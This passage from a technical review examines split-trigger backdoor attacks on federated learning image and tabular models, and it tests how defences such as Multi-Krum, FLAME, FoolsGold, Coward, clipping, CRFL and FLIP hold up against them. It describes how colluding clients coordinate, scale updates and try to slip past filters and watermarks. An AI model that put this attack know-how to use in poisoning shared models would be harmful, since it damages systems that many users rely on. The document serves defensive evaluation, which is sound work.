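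To increase each client's contribution to the backdoor, the attackers also choose the trigger's position separately for each image, so that the poisoned image resembles the target class as closely as possible. They then keep only the poisoned images whose effect on the model points most strongly in the backdoor's overall direction.

Feng and colleagues report an average gain of 29.7% in attack success with 14.3% fewer malicious clients than earlier attacks, and a reduction of up to 98.2% in the minimum number of clients for a trigger of nine pieces. The 98.2% follows from the formula, because their attack needs nine clients instead of 510, and DBA would also need only nine. It reflects how impractical FCBA becomes with many pieces and is weak evidence of how well an attack with nine clients works. The 14.3% would fit a much smaller saving, 12 clients instead of 14.

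### Agreeing in advance or talking in every round

In DBA and FCBA, the attackers coordinate only before the attack starts. Both attacks are robust to random selection in the sense that no attacker has to wait for another, but if an attacker is not selected, the others do not supply its piece of the trigger.

SADBA requires the attackers selected by the server to contact one another before training, and each divides its scaling factor by K, the number selected. This solves the collision problem that FCBA leaves open. The attackers also compare how well their local models have learned the backdoor, because under random selection some controlled clients train often and others hardly at all. Those that have fallen behind are supposed to train for longer and with larger steps.

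As printed, Feng and colleagues' rule gives the extra training to clients whose backdoor loss is *below* the average. A low loss normally means that a model has already learned the task, so the rule would give more training to the clients that are ahead. Feng and colleagues say the aim is to help slow clients catch up, which suggests that the inequality is reversed.

Other attacks coordinate the updates themselves. In one that Lian and colleagues call cooperative DBA, the attackers jointly rotate and scale their updates before sending them. Its designers tested it with all four attackers among the ten participants in every round. An attack that needed all four in the same round could almost never run under random selection. CoBA, in which the attackers optimise a common trigger together, was tested under random selection, but with a fifth of all clients controlled by the attacker, so an average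 round included two attackers.

Lian and colleagues count the side channel and the synchronised participation as burdens of coordination during training. The burden of the side channel depends on who the attackers are. A single person running fake clients on one server has no such burden, because the clients already share a machine. Infected phones would have to message each other or a control server within the few minutes that a round may last, and this traffic could give them away. Colluding companies could telephone each other, but the calls would leave a record.

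Attacks that optimise the trigger during training, such as A3FL and IBA, also require the controlled clients to keep exchanging the current trigger, which Dao and colleagues consider unrealistic. But in their CIFAR-10 tests, both attacks were far stronger than any fixed or split pattern, with success rates of 96.9% and 100% under plain averaging. An attacker whose clients can easily communicate would therefore gain more from sharing an optimised trigger than from synchronising the pieces of a fixed one.

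### What share of clients could an attacker control?

Most published attacks assume that the attackers control a large share of the clients. That share is 10% in SATA and in the attack by Dao and colleagues, 14% in FCBA, and 20% in CoBA. The attack with natural-looking triggers in *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) uses 10% to 20%. Of the 15 papers that Lian and colleagues audited, nine report the share of attackers in their DBA runs. Seven of these use at least 20%, and one uses six clients out of ten. Only a few attacks work with a smaller share. CollaPois, in which the attackers use one common backdoored model instead of splitting a trigger, has been studied with 0.1% to 1% of several thousand clients.

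These settings, which researchers chose for simulations, don't show what an attacker could achieve against a deployed system. A share such as 10% also partly reflects the simulations' size. Splitting a trigger four ways takes at least four clients, which is 4% of the total when there are only 100.

In a large network, an attacker can deliver the same four pieces while controlling a much smaller share of the clients. For example, if a million phones take part and the server selects 1,000 per round, the attacker might control 4,000 phones (0.4%), with 1,000 for each piece. Each piece then reaches the model in about 63% of rounds, and all four arrive together in about one round in six, which hardly ever happened in the simulation with 100 clients. This attacker would not need overlapping pieces to make up for absent clients, because many clients hold each piece.

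The harder problem is that those 4,000 phones supply only four of the 1,000 updates in an average round, or 0.4%, whereas the attackers in the 2026 experiments supplied 4% and those in DBA's repeated schedule 40%. To match the 4%, the attacker would need 40,000 phones, however much of the trigger each one held, or would have to multiply every update by ten and risk detection. Splitting the trigger does not fix the weakness that Sun and colleagues found in attacks with less than 1% of clients.

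In a phone network, attackers also cannot assume that their clients will take part again. SADBA's comparison of which clients have fallen behind would therefore rarely apply, and an attack that needs the same four clients to return every ten rounds would not work.

If a consortium of ten hospitals trains a model and all of them join every round, no piece of the trigger goes missing. Four dishonest hospitals would reproduce DBA's repeated schedule exactly, with 40% of the weight. Four hospitals seem unlikely to agree to this, though one intruder might break into several that use the same software. A single dishonest hospital would hold 10% of the weight in every round and, with nobody to split the trigger with, could train on all of it.

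## Does splitting the trigger hide the attackers from a server that checks each update?

In tests with equal numbers of attackers, filters mostly caught split-trigger clients about as often as whole-trigger ones, and sometimes much more often. Xie and colleagues had claimed earlier, in 2020, that splitting the trigger makes an attack stealthier as well as stronger, but their evidence for stealth compares four split-trigger clients with one whole-trigger client. Most of the extra strength also came from having more attackers.

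### What a server can measure, and the filters that use it

An update is a list of numbers, one for each model parameter, or about 11 million for ResNet-18. The server can treat the list as a vector whose length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It can compare two updates by the Euclidean distance between their vectors, or by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

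In a model with only two parameters, the update (3, 4) has length 5. The update (6, 8) is twice as long and lies 5 units away from (3, 4), but it has the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1 and a filter that checks only direction would not distinguish them. The update (4, −3) also has length 5, so a filter that checks only length would not distinguish it from (3, 4), even though the two are at right angles and their cosine similarity is 0.

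A server that stores earlier updates can also compare clients' updates over many rounds. It can rebuild a client's local model by adding the client's update to the model it sent out, then test how the rebuilt model behaves on chosen inputs.

Multi-Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its nearest neighbours, then averages only the updates with the lowest scores. The operator chooses f, the number of malicious updates to guard against in each round. With ten updates and f = 2, each score covers the six nearest neighbours (n − f − 2). The version that Lian and colleagues tested keeps the eight updates with the lowest scores, so it drops two in every round, even when nobody is attacking.

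RFA (robust federated aggregation) replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. One extreme update can move an average any distance, but every update pulls on the geometric median with the same strength, regardless of distance. The method tolerates outliers as long as they hold less than half of the total weight. But it doesn't reject any updates, and four attackers pulling in the same direction have four times the pull of one.

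FoolsGold, the defence from *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, adds up each client's past updates and computes the cosine similarity between the totals. Fake clients with a common goal should have totals that point in the same direction, unlike honest clients with uneven data, so FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose totals look alike. It needs no estimate of the number of attackers, but it cannot recognise an attacker who works alone.

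*FLAME* (2021) clusters updates, discards those whose direction is far from the main group's, then shortens long updates and adds noise. FLTrust requires the server to have its own small clean dataset. The server trains on it to get a reference update, ignores clients whose updates point away from the reference, and gives the others more weight the closer their direction is to the reference. It also rescales every update to the reference's length. Lian and colleagues gave the server 100 images for this, but Dao and colleagues object that a server with clean data contradicts the privacy guarantees of federated learning.

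### The argument for stealth

On MNIST, a split-trigger attacker teaches the model a pattern of 4 pixels instead of 16. If a smaller pattern needs a smaller change to the model, the attacker's update should lie closer to the honest ones, which would help it get past Multi-Krum and RFA. The attackers also train on different pieces of the trigger, so their updates should resemble one another less than if they all used the full trigger, which would help them get past FoolsGold.

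However, a smaller pattern may not produce a smaller update. A split-trigger attacker relabels as many images as a whole-trigger attacker, but each image contains less of the trigger for the network to recognise. In the earlier four-weight example, a whole-trigger attacker adds 2 to each of four weights, an update of length √(4 × 2²) = 4. A split-trigger attacker adds 8 to a single weight, an update of length 8, which is twice as long.

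The example does support the point about resemblance. Four whole-trigger attackers send identical updates, with a cosine similarity of 1, while four split-trigger attackers send updates at right angles to one another, with a cosine similarity of 0. But the example leaves out the target label. All the attackers teach the model to give the same answer, so that part of their updates should be similar whichever piece of the trigger they use.

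Differences between their updates can also make the attackers easier to detect. Multi-Krum and FLAME treat a close group of updates as the honest majority, and attackers are less likely to pass for that group if their updates are scattered than if they are nearly identical.

### The 2020 evidence

Xie and colleagues tested RFA and FoolsGold on the repeated schedule, because scaled updates are easier to detect.

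The split trigger did better than a single attacker against both defences, RFA and FoolsGold. Under RFA, the single attacker failed on Tiny-ImageNet for at least 80 rounds while the split attack succeeded. The split attack also had a much higher success rate on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on the loan data the single attacker took over 20 rounds longer to implant its backdoor. Under FoolsGold on MNIST, the split attack had a 91.55% success rate at round 30, compared with 2.91% for the single attacker.

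To explain these results, Xie and colleagues measured how far each attacker's update was from the geometric median and how much weight FoolsGold gave it. The figures below are averages. The loan experiments used three split-trigger attackers, and the image experiments used four.

| Dataset | Distance from median, each split attacker | Distance, single attacker | FoolsGold weight, each split attacker | Sum of split attackers' weights | Weight, single attacker |
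|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan records | 0.71 to 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.31 to 0.57 | 1.18 | 0.98 |
| MNIST | 1.03 to 1.48 | 2.57 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 3.98 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 148 to 175 | 196 | 0.26 to 0.87 | 1.82 | 0.79 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 43 to 397 | 431 | 0.26 to 0.88 | 2.35 | 0.99 |

The split attackers were closer to the median than the single attacker on every dataset. On MNIST, the single attacker was about twice as far away, but on the loan data the gap was small compared with the variation, which was about 0.5 for every attacker.

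Part of this gap probably comes from the number of attackers, since four clients pull the median towards themselves more than one client does. A successful attack also reduces the attackers' distance from the median, because once the backdoor is in the shared model they have little left to change and their updates shrink. A single attacker whose backdoor keeps failing has to send the same large change every round. A run with four whole-trigger attackers would have separated these effects from the effect of splitting, but the 2020 paper doesn't include one.

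The FoolsGold weights are even weaker evidence that splitting hides the attackers. On CIFAR-10, the four split attackers had an average weight of about 0.46, and the single attacker had 0.79. FoolsGold therefore treated the split attackers as more suspicious on average, although one of the four kept a weight of 0.87. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to the attackers' shared target label. In their account, the split attack wins because its attackers' weights can add up to more than the single attacker's, so the advantage comes from having more attackers rather than from being harder to detect.

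On MNIST, every attacker kept nearly full weight. The single attacker had no partner to resemble, so FoolsGold had no reason to reduce its weight. The four split attackers did have partners, and they may have kept their weight because their updates looked different from one another. This is the best evidence for stealth in the table, but it is unclear whether four whole-trigger attackers would have lost weight in the same setting. The difference between 91.55% and 2.91% doesn't resolve this, because the split attackers together had four times the weight of the single attacker.

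In an appendix, Xie and colleagues also report tests against Multi-Krum and Bulyan. Bulyan selects updates with Krum and then, for each parameter, averages only the values near the median. Under Multi-Krum, the split attack did better than the single attacker on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and neither attack did well on MNIST or the loan data. Under Bulyan, the split attack did better on CIFAR-10, and both attacks failed on the other datasets. Xie and colleagues suggest that malicious updates stand out in simple tasks because honest clients quickly agree on the right direction.

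The Multi-Krum test also favoured the split attack. On the image datasets, the server kept eight of 12 updates and excluded the four it ranked worst. It would exclude the single attacker if its update was among those four. To exclude all four split attackers, the server had to rank their updates as exactly the four worst. If one honest client's update was unusual enough to take one of those places, an attacker's update would be kept.

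### Uneven data hides both kinds of attacker

Xie and colleagues found that the split attack beat RFA and FoolsGold more easily on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet when clients' data were more uneven. Uneven data should also help a whole-trigger attacker hide, and later work confirms that it does.

Li, Gu and colleagues (*Coward*, 2025) measured updates from 100 clients with very uneven CIFAR-10 data (α = 0.3). One client was malicious and used an ordinary pixel trigger. Its updates were slightly shorter than those of most honest clients, and filters most often misjudged the honest clients with long updates.

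They then tested filters against a single whole-trigger attacker at different levels of unevenness. When α fell from 0.9 to 0.3, the share of malicious updates that FLAME caught fell from 99% to 62% on CIFAR-10 and from 97% to 5% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The share that Multi-Krum caught on CIFAR-100 fell from 98% to 2%. A whole-trigger attacker can therefore hide almost completely from these filters if the honest clients differ enough from one another.

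### Tests with equal numbers of attackers

Lian and colleagues put a filter on the server and repeated their main experiment with four attackers, random participation and the compact layout. The table shows attack success at the end of the attack and the share of malicious updates that the filter accepted, averaged over five seeds.

| Data and filter | Attack success, full trigger | Attack success, split trigger | Updates accepted, full trigger | Updates accepted, split trigger |
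|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Multi-Krum | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| MNIST, FLAME | 0.1% | 0.1% | 19.6% | 23.1% |
| MNIST, FLTrust | 0.2% | 0.2% | 11.9% | 10.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Multi-Krum | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, FLAME | 1.7% | 0.8% | 19.1% | 21.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, FLTrust | 2.7% | 2.5% | 20.4% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10, FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% | 21.8% | 16.6% |
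| CIFAR-10, FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% | 63.5% | 58.2% |

On CIFAR-10, all three filters accepted fewer updates from the split-trigger attack than from the whole-trigger attack. With the filters, the whole-trigger attack succeeded 9.4% to 27.7% of the time and the split-trigger attack 3.0% to 8.8%. Without a filter, both succeeded about 87% of the time, so the filters reduced the split-trigger attack's success more.

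Both kinds of attacker were conspicuous to Multi-Krum, which accepted between 1% and 5% of the malicious updates. A server that dropped two of ten updates at random would accept 80% of them. FLTrust accepted more than half of the malicious updates on CIFAR-10 but still limited the attacks, presumably because it gives an accepted update little weight when its direction differs from the reference.

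FLAME accepted split updates about three percentage points more often than unsplit ones on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Each run had around 80 malicious updates, so over five seeds the difference is roughly a dozen updates out of 400. Multi-Krum's half-point difference on Fashion-MNIST comes to about two updates. If splitting has any stealth benefit here, it is small, and neither attack reached 3% success on these datasets. The split trigger's low success is weak evidence that the filters stopped it, because it often failed on these datasets without any filter.

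When the attackers held overlapping pieces of the trigger, FLAME accepted 17.3% of their updates on CIFAR-10 and FLTrust accepted 64.0%. The attack's success rate was 17.8% against FLAME and 9.6% against FLTrust, higher than with separate pieces but lower than with the full trigger.

These results come from a corrected experiment. The first version of the code passed batch-normalization statistics (the running averages a network keeps of its internal signals) through the filters. This broke the CIFAR-10 runs, so Lian and colleagues repeated all of them. They did not test the filters on the corner layout, where the split trigger is strongest, or test RFA and FoolsGold, the two defences in the main text of the 2020 paper.

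Dao and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10, with ten attackers among 100 clients and random participation. Attack success is averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack, and the last two columns show the share of malicious updates that each detector caught.

| Server's rule | Attack success, full trigger | Attack success, split trigger | Caught, full trigger | Caught, split trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
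| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 37.8% | | |
| RFA | 81.0% | 61.6% | | |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 22.6% | | |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2% | 3.4% | 83.0% | 83.7% |
| FLAME | 84.2% | 49.6% | 11.5% | 35.6% |
| DeepSight | 68.2% | 24.3% | 10.4% | 16.6% |
| RFLBAT | 39.0% | 16.7% | 36.2% | 37.9% |
| FLDetector | 51.9% | 30.4% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 81.6% | 2.1% | 66.6% | 100.0% |

DeepSight groups clients by how their models make predictions, and RFLBAT compares updates after reducing them to their main directions of variation. FLDetector predicts a client's update from that client's earlier updates and flags large deviations. BackdoorIndicator tests each client's model on data the server has prepared.

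The full trigger succeeded more often under every rule in the table, and no detector there caught fewer split-trigger clients than whole-trigger ones. Among the other rules they tested on CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues found one exception, Robust Learning Rate, which adjusts the server's learning rate for each parameter according to the signs of the clients' updates. Under it, the split trigger reached 23.4% and the full trigger 11.3%, though both peaked at 100%. Compared with no defence, RFA raised the success of both attacks by about 23 points, so it gave the split trigger no special advantage. FoolsGold raised the full trigger's success by 28 points and lowered the split trigger's by 15, the opposite of what the stealth argument predicts. It is unclear why. Even without an attack, FoolsGold left the model with a clean accuracy of 10.2%, compared with 74.8% under plain averaging.

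Multi-Krum performed well, but Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would have to estimate.

FLAME did worse than chance in this test. In rounds with at least one attacker, about 1.5 of the ten updates were malicious on average, so a filter that flagged updates at random would be right about 15% of the time. Only 4.1% of the updates that FLAME flagged were malicious when the attackers used the full trigger, and 11.7% when they used pieces. It was therefore more likely to flag an honest update than a malicious one. In the runs by Lian and colleagues, FLAME stopped about four fifths of malicious updates. The two experiments differ in the number of attackers and the share of poisoned images, among other things, so the detection rate in one is a poor guide to the rate in the other.

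Papers that test a filter only on DBA can't settle the question either. The *FLAME* paper reports that the filter cut DBA's success to 3.2%, but according to the audit by Lian and colleagues, it doesn't state how many clients ran the attack or include a whole-trigger attack with the same number of attackers. *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning* (2023) found that Multi-Krum stopped a model replacement attack but had almost no effect on DBA. A model replacement attacker scales up its update, which makes it easy for a distance filter to spot whatever its trigger, so this comparison doesn't show that splitting the trigger hides the attackers.

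### When attackers make up a large share of the clients

Li and colleagues compared attackers who all behave identically with an equal number of DBA attackers. They raised the attackers' share to 30%, 50% and 70%, which is far more than most real attackers could control but shows what happens when attackers are no longer outliers. Each cell gives the percentage of malicious clients caught on CIFAR-10, first for identical attackers and then for DBA attackers.

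| Detector | 30% attackers | 50% attackers | 70% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 100 / 100 | 3.0 / 22.8 | 29.0 / 31.1 |
| FLAME | 100 / 100 | 21.5 / 60.5 | 31.3 / 42.0 |
| FoolsGold | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 99.2 / 98.2 | 99.1 / 98.6 | 99.4 / 98.8 |
| Coward | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

At the 50% level, FLAME caught almost three times as many split-trigger attackers as attackers with identical triggers. This is probably because attackers with identical triggers send nearly the same update and so form the closest group, which the filter treats as the honest majority. Split-trigger attackers are more spread out and lose some of this protection. RFLBAT was an exception. At the 30% level, it caught 28.0% of split-trigger attackers and 39.4% of those with identical triggers.

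FoolsGold caught every attacker in both groups, although it also flagged between 13% and 34% of honest clients. Splitting the trigger did not make the colluders different enough from one another to avoid detection. When attackers used separate triggers with different target labels, FoolsGold caught only 23% to 38% of them. This supports the idea that colluders resemble one another mainly because they share a target label, as all DBA attackers do.

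### Testing how each client's model behaves

In BackdoorIndicator and Coward, the server plants something in the shared model before sending it out and checks what remains when clients return the model, rather than looking for outliers. The server has no access to the clients' kind of data, so it uses unrelated images, such as handwritten characters for a model that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs.

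BackdoorIndicator relies on the finding that a new backdoor helps preserve an older one with the same target label. The server gives unrelated images random labels and trains the shared model on them. An honest client's training should mostly erase these associations, while a malicious client's training should preserve the ones that match its target label. The server rejects a client if its returned model still gives one of the planted labels to nearly all the images that were assigned it (more than 95% in the tests by Li and colleagues).

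This doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like or how many attackers there are, which explains the steady detection rates above. Its weakness is that an honest model can exceed the threshold by chance and be flagged, because neural networks often assign unfamiliar images to some class with high confidence. Li and colleagues found that BackdoorIndicator flagged 16% to 18% of honest clients when tested against DBA.

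Dao and colleagues had much worse results. BackdoorIndicator flagged all the split-trigger updates, but only 13.7% of the updates it flagged were malicious, about the same share as if it had flagged every update. In rounds without attackers, it flagged 99.1% of clients. The split trigger's 2.1% success rate under this defence therefore doesn't show that BackdoorIndicator can tell split-trigger attackers from honest clients.

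Coward reverses the test. It uses the finding that a new backdoor tends to erase an older one with a *different* target label. The server works in three steps:

1. It trains the shared model briefly on 1,000 unrelated images with fixed labels. It also adds a trigger of its own to a fifth of them, with a label that it chooses. This harmless backdoor serves as a watermark.
2. Clients train the model as usual. Honest training weakens the watermark a little, while an attacker's backdoor training largely erases it.
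3. The server tests each returned model on the watermarked images and rejects the client if fewer than 5% of them still get the chosen label.

An honest model's overconfidence on unfamiliar images does less harm with Coward, because a high score makes a client look less suspicious. Against DBA, Coward caught every attacker and wrongly flagged 9.7% to 11.2% of honest clients. The results were nearly the same when all attackers used the same trigger, so splitting the trigger made little difference.

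Attackers who know about Coward can try to preserve the watermark by guessing its label. When an attacker tried a new guess in every round, the detection rate fell from 100% to 62.5%. However, the attacker's own backdoor reached only 22.9% success in the shared model, because training on a second label interfered with it. Li and colleagues argue that any such attacker faces this conflict, though they tested only one guessing strategy. Coward also requires the server to alter the model it sends to every client, which some operators may not want to do.

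Two other recent detectors, BoBa and AlignIns, were tested against DBA. BoBa infers what kind of data each client holds, sorts clients into overlapping groups and has the groups vote on which clients are malicious. This is meant to keep it from mistaking uneven data for an attack. AlignIns examines the direction of each update. According to Lian and colleagues, DBA controlled 20% of the clients in the AlignIns tests, but it is not stated whether the server sampled those clients or the experimenters placed them in each round. The tests also did not include a comparable whole-trigger attack, so they can show whether AlignIns stops DBA but not whether splitting the trigger makes detection harder.

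### When the server can't see single updates

All these filters need each client's update, which secure aggregation hides from the server. In the standard protocol, each pair of clients agrees on a random number for every parameter. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose two clients have the values 3 and 5 for a parameter and agree on the number 40. They send 43 and −35. The server learns nothing about a client's value from the number that client sends, but the sum is still 8.

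With secure aggregation, the server gets the correct total and can update the shared model, but it can't compute the distances that Multi-Krum needs, compare clients' histories as FoolsGold does, or test any client's model. Operators still have good reason to use secure aggregation, because updates can reveal private information about clients' training data.

Secure aggregation hides each attacker's update from the server whether or not the attackers split the trigger, so a DBA attacker gains no stealth from using only a piece of it. Scaling up an update also becomes less risky because the server can't tell which client sent one a hundred times too large, although the total may still look unusual.

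*RFLPA* (2024) combines secure aggregation with protection against poisoning. It trained an MNIST model about as well with 30% attackers as with none, while plain averaging did much worse. It also lost little accuracy on triggered images under two backdoor attacks, an ordinary fixed trigger and a scaling attack. Neither attack splits its trigger, but the results by Lian and Dao and colleagues give little reason to expect a split trigger to be harder to stop.

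Some attacks evade filters more directly than by splitting the trigger. The attacker's clients coordinate their updates so that each one looks ordinary but their sum still carries the backdoor. Lian and colleagues point out that defences that examine the combined update or the shared model's behaviour have hardly been tested against such attacks.

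## Can defences that do not single out clients remove a split backdoor?

A server can also defend against a backdoor without identifying the malicious clients. It can limit how far any client moves the shared model, search the model for a hidden trigger, or repair the model after training. Several of these methods need only the shared model, so the server can still use them when secure aggregation hides the individual updates. In the one experiment that compared repairs on split and full triggers, the only repair that weakened either backdoor was Neural Cleanse, which searches for the trigger and then retrains the model to ignore it. It was much less effective when the pieces of a split trigger were in the corners of the image.

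### Limiting what each client can contribute

The simplest limit is a maximum length S for every update. The server multiplies any update u longer than S by S/‖u‖, which shortens it without changing its direction. After averaging, the server adds a small random number to every parameter, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. This noise is meant to mask any remaining malicious change.

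Clipping limits the length of each client's update, so an attacker gains nothing by scaling an update past the limit S. If S = 2 and an attacker multiplies an update of length 2 by 100, the server cuts it back to 2. But the limit applies to each client separately, so four attackers can still push the model four times as far as one.

Clipping could also hinder split-trigger attackers more than whole-trigger attackers. In the earlier four-weight example, a whole-trigger attacker sends an update of length 4 and a split-trigger attacker sends one of length 8. With S = 4, the server leaves the first update unchanged and halves the second. After one round each piece scores 1 instead of 2, so the full trigger scores 4, short of the 8 it needs. After two rounds it scores 8 and works. In this example clipping only delays the attack, but in a real system honest training would weaken the backdoor in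 the meantime.

Lian and colleagues tested this defence with four attackers, random participation and the compact layout. They set S to the median length of honest updates, so the server also shortened about half of the honest ones. On CIFAR-10 they chose a noise level that lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points in a trial run. Twice the noise lowered it by 2.1 points, and ten times the noise lowered it by 16.1. The table shows attack success with and without the defence.

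| Data and network | Full trigger | Two neighbouring pieces each | One piece each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 92.0% → 0.4% | 78.8% → 0.2% | 36.0% → 0.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional | 94.4% → 66.2% | 94.3% → 11.8% | 40.6% → 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.0% → 71.5% | 88.4% → 70.6% | 86.4% → 60.7% |

The defence stopped every attack on MNIST and none on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, the split attack was already failing without any defence because its attackers trained for too few passes, so the gap between 66.2% and 2.2% is poor evidence that split triggers are much weaker against the defence. The middle column gives a fairer comparison. Attackers with two pieces each did as well as those with the full trigger when there was no defence, but clipping and noise cut their success rate to 11.8%. On that network, the defence does seem to weaken attacks more when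 the attackers' images carry less of the trigger. On CIFAR-10, attackers with two pieces lost about as much as those with the full trigger.

*Beyond Traditional Threats*, which introduced the 14-client attack FCBA, tried a range of clipping limits and noise levels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A tighter limit weakened the backdoor and barely changed clean accuracy, while more noise weakened the backdoor but also lowered clean accuracy. FCBA lasted longer than DBA at every setting, and the paper concludes that this kind of defence is not good enough against it. That conclusion seems hasty, since a limit that weakens the backdoor with so little effect on clean accuracy is worth tightening further. The comparison with DBA is also uneven, because a limit on each injection allows FCBA's 14 injections 3.5 times the total influence of DBA's four.

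### A guarantee that shrinks as attackers join

Clipping and noise can also support a mathematical guarantee. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, provided the first one for backdoors in ordinary federated training. Chulin Xie led both this work and the paper that introduced DBA. The method, whose name stands for certifiably robust federated learning, has three steps:

1. After averaging, the server clips the whole shared model, not the separate updates, to a maximum length ρ.
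2. It adds noise to every parameter and sends the noisy model to the clients for the next round.
3. After the last round, it makes 1,000 copies of the final model, adds fresh noise to each, and lets the copies vote on every input.

Poisoning shifts the final model away from where clean training would have left it. If the shift is small compared with the noise, noisy copies of the poisoned model are much like noisy copies of the clean one, and the same label wins the vote. The guarantee holds for triggers up to a certain size, called the certified radius, which is measured by the length of the change the trigger makes to an input.

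For R attackers who all behave alike, the formula simplifies to

radius = (1/R) × σ/(L × a) × √( −ln(1 − (√pA − √pB)²) / (2C) )

Here a is the product of an attacker's weight in the average, its scaling factor, its number of training steps, its learning rate and its share of poisoned images. pA is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote, and pB is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. L limits how strongly a change to an input can affect training. C lies between 0 and 1 and can shrink as more honest rounds follow the attack.

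The radius is therefore inversely proportional to the number of attackers. On MNIST, Xie and colleagues used 20 clients, a scaling factor of 10, 30 training steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and 5 poisoned images in every 100. With equal client weights, a = 0.05 × 10 × 30 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00075. The noise level was 0.01, and L was about 4.1 in the attack round. If the winning label gets at least 70% of the votes and the runner-up at most 10%, the radius is about 1.3 for one attacker and 0.32 for four.

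Those triggers are much smaller than DBA's, so the guarantee does not cover DBA's white bars. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, DBA's 16 white pixels on a black MNIST background have a length of √16 = 4, and one piece has a length of 2. The attackers in the *CRFL* experiments used triggers of length 0.1.

The theorem behind the formula also allows each attacker a trigger of a different size, so it can compare the attacks that the 2020 experiments did not separate. Let d be the length of the full trigger. A piece with a quarter of the pixels has length d/2. The theorem then assigns a threat of a × d to one attacker with the whole trigger, 4 × a × d to four such attackers, and 2 × a × d to four attackers with one piece each. The split attack therefore poses half the threat of four whole-trigger attackers, but twice that of one. These worst-case limits do not predict success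 rates. In the undefended CIFAR-10 runs, four clients did about equally well with whole or split triggers by the end of the attack.

The proof assumes a convex loss, meaning a bowl-shaped error surface with no false minima, which neural networks do not have. All the experiments used a single-layer model because calculating L for deeper networks is an unsolved problem. The proof also assumes that all attackers attack once, in the same round, while DBA's scaled schedule spreads them over several rounds. Xie and colleagues suggest applying the proof to each attack period in turn, but did not test this. Their experiments also measure the change to the image but not the change to the label.

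An operator can still run the same procedure on a neural network, but without the guarantee. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* tested it against F3BA, the attack the paper introduces. Noise strong enough to neutralise F3BA in most rounds also reduced the model's clean accuracy by nearly half. The paper varied the noise only for F3BA and tested DBA at a single noise level, so it doesn't establish how much clean accuracy a model would lose if the noise were strong enough to stop a split trigger.

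### Searching the model for its trigger

Neural Cleanse, which researchers developed for models trained in one place, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model alone. For each class, it looks for the smallest mark that makes the model assign any image to that class. The mark consists of a mask m, which sets how strongly each pixel changes, and a pattern δ, which sets the new colours. A marked image is (1 − m) × x + m × δ, and the search minimises

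[loss for classifying marked images as the target class] + α × [sum of the mask]

The first term pushes the mark to change the model's prediction to the target class, and the second keeps the mark small. Getting a model to classify a ship as a bird normally takes a large mark, so if changing a few pixels is enough to make the model predict a class, that class probably has a backdoor. The defender then adds the reconstructed mark to clean images, keeps their correct labels and trains the model on them to ignore the mark.

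A split backdoor could defeat this method. After split training, one bar often triggers the backdoor nearly as well as all four. The search selects for small marks, so it might find only one bar. The defender would then erase that bar, and the other three would still work.

The method also needs clean images, which a server in federated learning may not have. *FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) relies on the honest clients instead. In each round, an honest client receives the shared model, searches for small marks that make the model mistake one class for another, stamps them on its own images with the correct labels and trains on those images along with its ordinary data. Its update then works against the backdoor that the attackers' updates reinforce. The server averages all the updates as usual. The finished model gives no answer for an image if its confidence is below a threshold,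 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.4 for CIFAR-10.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with four attackers among the ten clients in every round, as in DBA's repeated schedule. They also ran each half of the defence separately. The table shows attack success.

| Data | No defence | Training against marks and refusal | Training only | Refusal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 1.9% | 22.4% | 51.8% |
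| Fashion-MNIST | 100.0% | 17.7% | 30.7% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 22.9% | 52.5% | 83.1% |

Neither the training nor the threshold is enough alone. Training against the marks lowers the model's confidence in the attacker's label, and the threshold then rejects many of these answers. Clean accuracy fell by 2.1 points on MNIST, 7.4 on Fashion-MNIST and 6.6 on CIFAR-10. A refusal counts as a failed attack in these figures, but the user still gets no answer, so an attacker who only wanted to block the correct answer would still succeed.

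FLIP also has a guarantee. For a one-layer model with one honest and one malicious client, Zhang and colleagues prove that the defence cannot make the backdoor stronger if the reconstructed mark is close enough to the real trigger at every pixel. The proof assumes a single real trigger, but a model trained on pieces of a trigger may have several, and a mark that matches one bar is not close to the full pattern.

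It isn't clear whether the FLIP attackers split their trigger. The main text describes an ordinary patch, but an appendix attributes one failed attack to each "local trigger" being too small, which suggests that the trigger was split. Lian and colleagues do not count FLIP among the papers that test DBA. *DBA-DFL* (2025) tested split triggers against FLIP in a network of clients without a central server.

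### Repairing the finished model

Fine-pruning assumes that a backdoor occupies parts of the network that ordinary images hardly activate. The defender runs clean images through the model and removes the least active channels (groups of neurons that each detect one feature). Brief training on clean images then restores some of the lost accuracy. Clean fine-tuning does only this extra training.

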